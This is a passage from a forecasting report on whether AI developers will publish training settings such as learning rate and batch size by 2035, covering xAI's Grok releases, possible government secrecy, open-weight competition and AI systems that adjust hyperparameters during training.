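In August 2025 xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5. Jiang reports in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China* that Elon Musk called it the company's best model of the previous year. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* reports that the model has 268 billion weights and eight experts, and describes its licence as restrictive.

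The Grok 2 release came after a year's delay and did not include a training recipe, so outsiders still didn't have the learning rate or batch size. European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* (2026) lists no training code, paper or data documentation for the release, and the model card covers only how to use the model.

xAI has also been slow to release the next model. Musk promised in August 2025 to open-source Grok 3 in about six months. TechBriefly (2026) reports that when someone on X asked him about it in February, he answered "Yes". By late July xAI still had not released it, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a short summary of a discussion on Reddit. That is a weak source, but the episode suggests that an informal promise from a chief executive isn't a dependable release policy.

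The loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic cover some models more than three and a half years old, but the companies included those models to show a trend, and a learning rate from 2023 would add little to the graph. A lab would need another reason to look up its old settings and have lawyers check them, such as scientific credit or a request from historians.

A lab's promise to publish a model's settings by a set date, such as three years after release, would be the best early sign of more disclosure. Google DeepMind already sets a time limit of this kind with its six-month embargo on strategic papers. xAI could also set a useful precedent by including a training report if it releases Grok 3.

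### Governments treat training methods as secrets

A government could decide that a lab's training methods matter to national security and forbid the lab to publish them. American law already allows this in other fields. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside the government. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government block publication of a patent application. Neither law would do much to keep training settings secret today, because the first covers nuclear technology and the second covers patent applications, which labs have little reason to file for training settings.

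There is little evidence so far that governments will classify training hyperparameters. China's draft controls would restrict some exports without making the technology a state secret. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes in the introduction to Mozilla's report that Washington debated a ban affecting open models in the summer of 2026 but declined to impose one. A government that won't ban the release of finished models seems unlikely to classify hyperparameters such as batch size.

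A pacing agreement could lead to more secrecy. The unused methods that worry Larsen and colleagues would become more valuable as they accumulated, which would increase the incentive to steal them. Officials might respond by restricting all documents about pretraining, including ordinary settings that would not need protection on their own. Outside evaluators might then need security clearances, and they might be able to publish even less than METR did after Anthropic's redactions.

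Early signs of government restrictions would include requiring pretraining researchers to hold security clearances or to submit their papers to an agency for review before publication. Such restrictions would also block the delayed release of old settings, since a lab could not lift the restrictions by itself.

### Open-weight challengers close up

The challengers could stop publishing if they catch up and have a lead to protect, or if their governments restrict exports. On 1 September 2026, the four highest-ranked models on a general index of AI ability were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla. The best open model was three points behind the leader.

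Mozilla also compares models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. That length has been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. A lag of 4.4 months is 4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling at the closed models' pace, which means that they can handle tasks 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued, the open models would catch up in roughly:

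0.8 / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

That would be around summer 2027. The calculation extends two short trends and leaves out the closed labs' unreleased models, so the date could easily be wrong. If it is roughly right, DeepSeek or Moonshot may have to choose between openness and protecting a lead before Cottier's five years are over.

If Alibaba and Moonshot stop releasing open models, other developers may replace them. Krywko reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told him that new open models might come from the big companies instead. But a new developer could release its weights and withhold its optimisation settings, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Public projects such as Apertus have less reason to become secretive, since they have no commercial lead to protect,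 but their models are much further from the frontier.

China has sent conflicting signals. At a conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI. Three months later the commerce ministry proposed its export controls. The simplest early sign of a move toward secrecy would be a new flagship report from DeepSeek that omits the peak learning rate, as Meta's did before Meta closed its models.

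### When AI systems design the training run

A sixth change would affect what a lab can disclose, whatever its policy. Four numbers describe GPT-3's whole learning-rate schedule, because the rate at any step depends only on how much text the model has been trained on so far.

An AI system in charge of a run could keep changing the settings in response to what it measured. The rule would then be:

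learning rate at step t = f(losses, gradients and other measurements up to step t)

If an AI system adjusts the hyperparameters during training, no short table can describe the run unless the adjustments follow a simple rule. The OPT team needed a graph to show the changes they made by hand, and an AI system could make many more, with separate settings for each layer.

If a system chooses hyperparameters during training, a lab could still publish a log of its choices. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and the system chooses five settings for each of 100 layers at every step. The log would contain 50 million numbers, about 1/32,000 of the number of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anyone who can download an open-weight model could download the log too.

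But the log would be less useful than GPT-3's table. If the system lowered the learning rate at step 40,000 because the loss spiked, another team with different data might not see a spike at that step. That team would need f, the method of choosing settings, which could itself be a large AI model that the lab keeps secret even if it publishes the log. The settings would also lose commercial value if a rival's AI could quickly find equally good ones. The lab would then have less reason to hide the log, but other developers would also have less use for it.

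The records might matter more for safety than a peak learning rate does now. Auditors would want to know which settings the AI system was allowed to change, what goal its developers gave it and whether a person approved its decisions. They might need this information to find out whether one model had affected its successor's behaviour.

The public evidence so far concerns AI's role in research generally, not whether people or AI systems set the learning rate in a main run. Anthropic says that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. Pachocki also wanted a measure of progress that would work however automated development became. Loss meets that requirement better than a list of settings, because anyone with access to the model and a test text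 can measure it without knowing how the model was trained.

### Three questions for 2035

Today the answer to each of these questions is no, and each could be settled on 31 December 2035. The probabilities are judgements made for this report.

| Question | Probability of yes | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best publicly available model from each of the three leading developers at the end of 2034. Has any of those developers published its model's peak learning rate and batch size within a year of release? | 8–20% | An open-weight developer reaches the top three and still prints its settings | DeepSeek stops printing them, or governments classify training methods |
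| Does a law or binding agreement require at least three leading developers to give an official body or independent auditor those settings, or the records containing them, without a specific request? | 35–55% | Labs accept a limit on loss, or a law gives inspectors access to training code | Lawmakers rely only on tests of finished models |
| Has OpenAI, Anthropic or Google published both settings for any closed flagship language model released from 2023 to 2030? | 30–50% | One lab adopts a time limit on secrecy | Copyright suits continue, or states restrict old methods too |

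The first estimate depends mostly on open-weight challengers. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an open-weight developer is among the top three at the end of 2034, and a 35% chance that such a developer would still publish both numbers. The combined chance is about 10%. The possibility that a closed lab changes its policy or a law requires publication adds perhaps another four points. The 35% is the more doubtful figure, because Alibaba already omits its learning rates and Moonshot disclosed less about Kimi K3 than about K2.

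The second probability is higher because a company loses less by showing its settings to an auditor than by publishing them. Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to admit outside evaluators, and governments have nine years to require such access. The probability is no higher than this because officials may decide they need only compute figures, safety tests and incident reports. Existing laws mostly take that approach.

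The answer to the third question will be yes if any of the three companies publishes the training settings for even one old model. By 2035 GPT-4 will be 12 years old, and its settings will have almost no competitive value. But none of the three companies has published any in nearly four years, and xAI released older weights without the settings. Leaks and court exhibits wouldn't count, because the question is about what the companies choose to publish.

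If an AI system varied the settings during a training run, the highest learning rate and largest batch size in the log would count as an answer to the first question. There is perhaps a 10–20% chance that at least one of the three leading models in 2034 will be trained by a method that has no learning rate or batch size. Its developer would have no such numbers to publish, so a forecaster should leave that model out rather than count it as evidence of secrecy.
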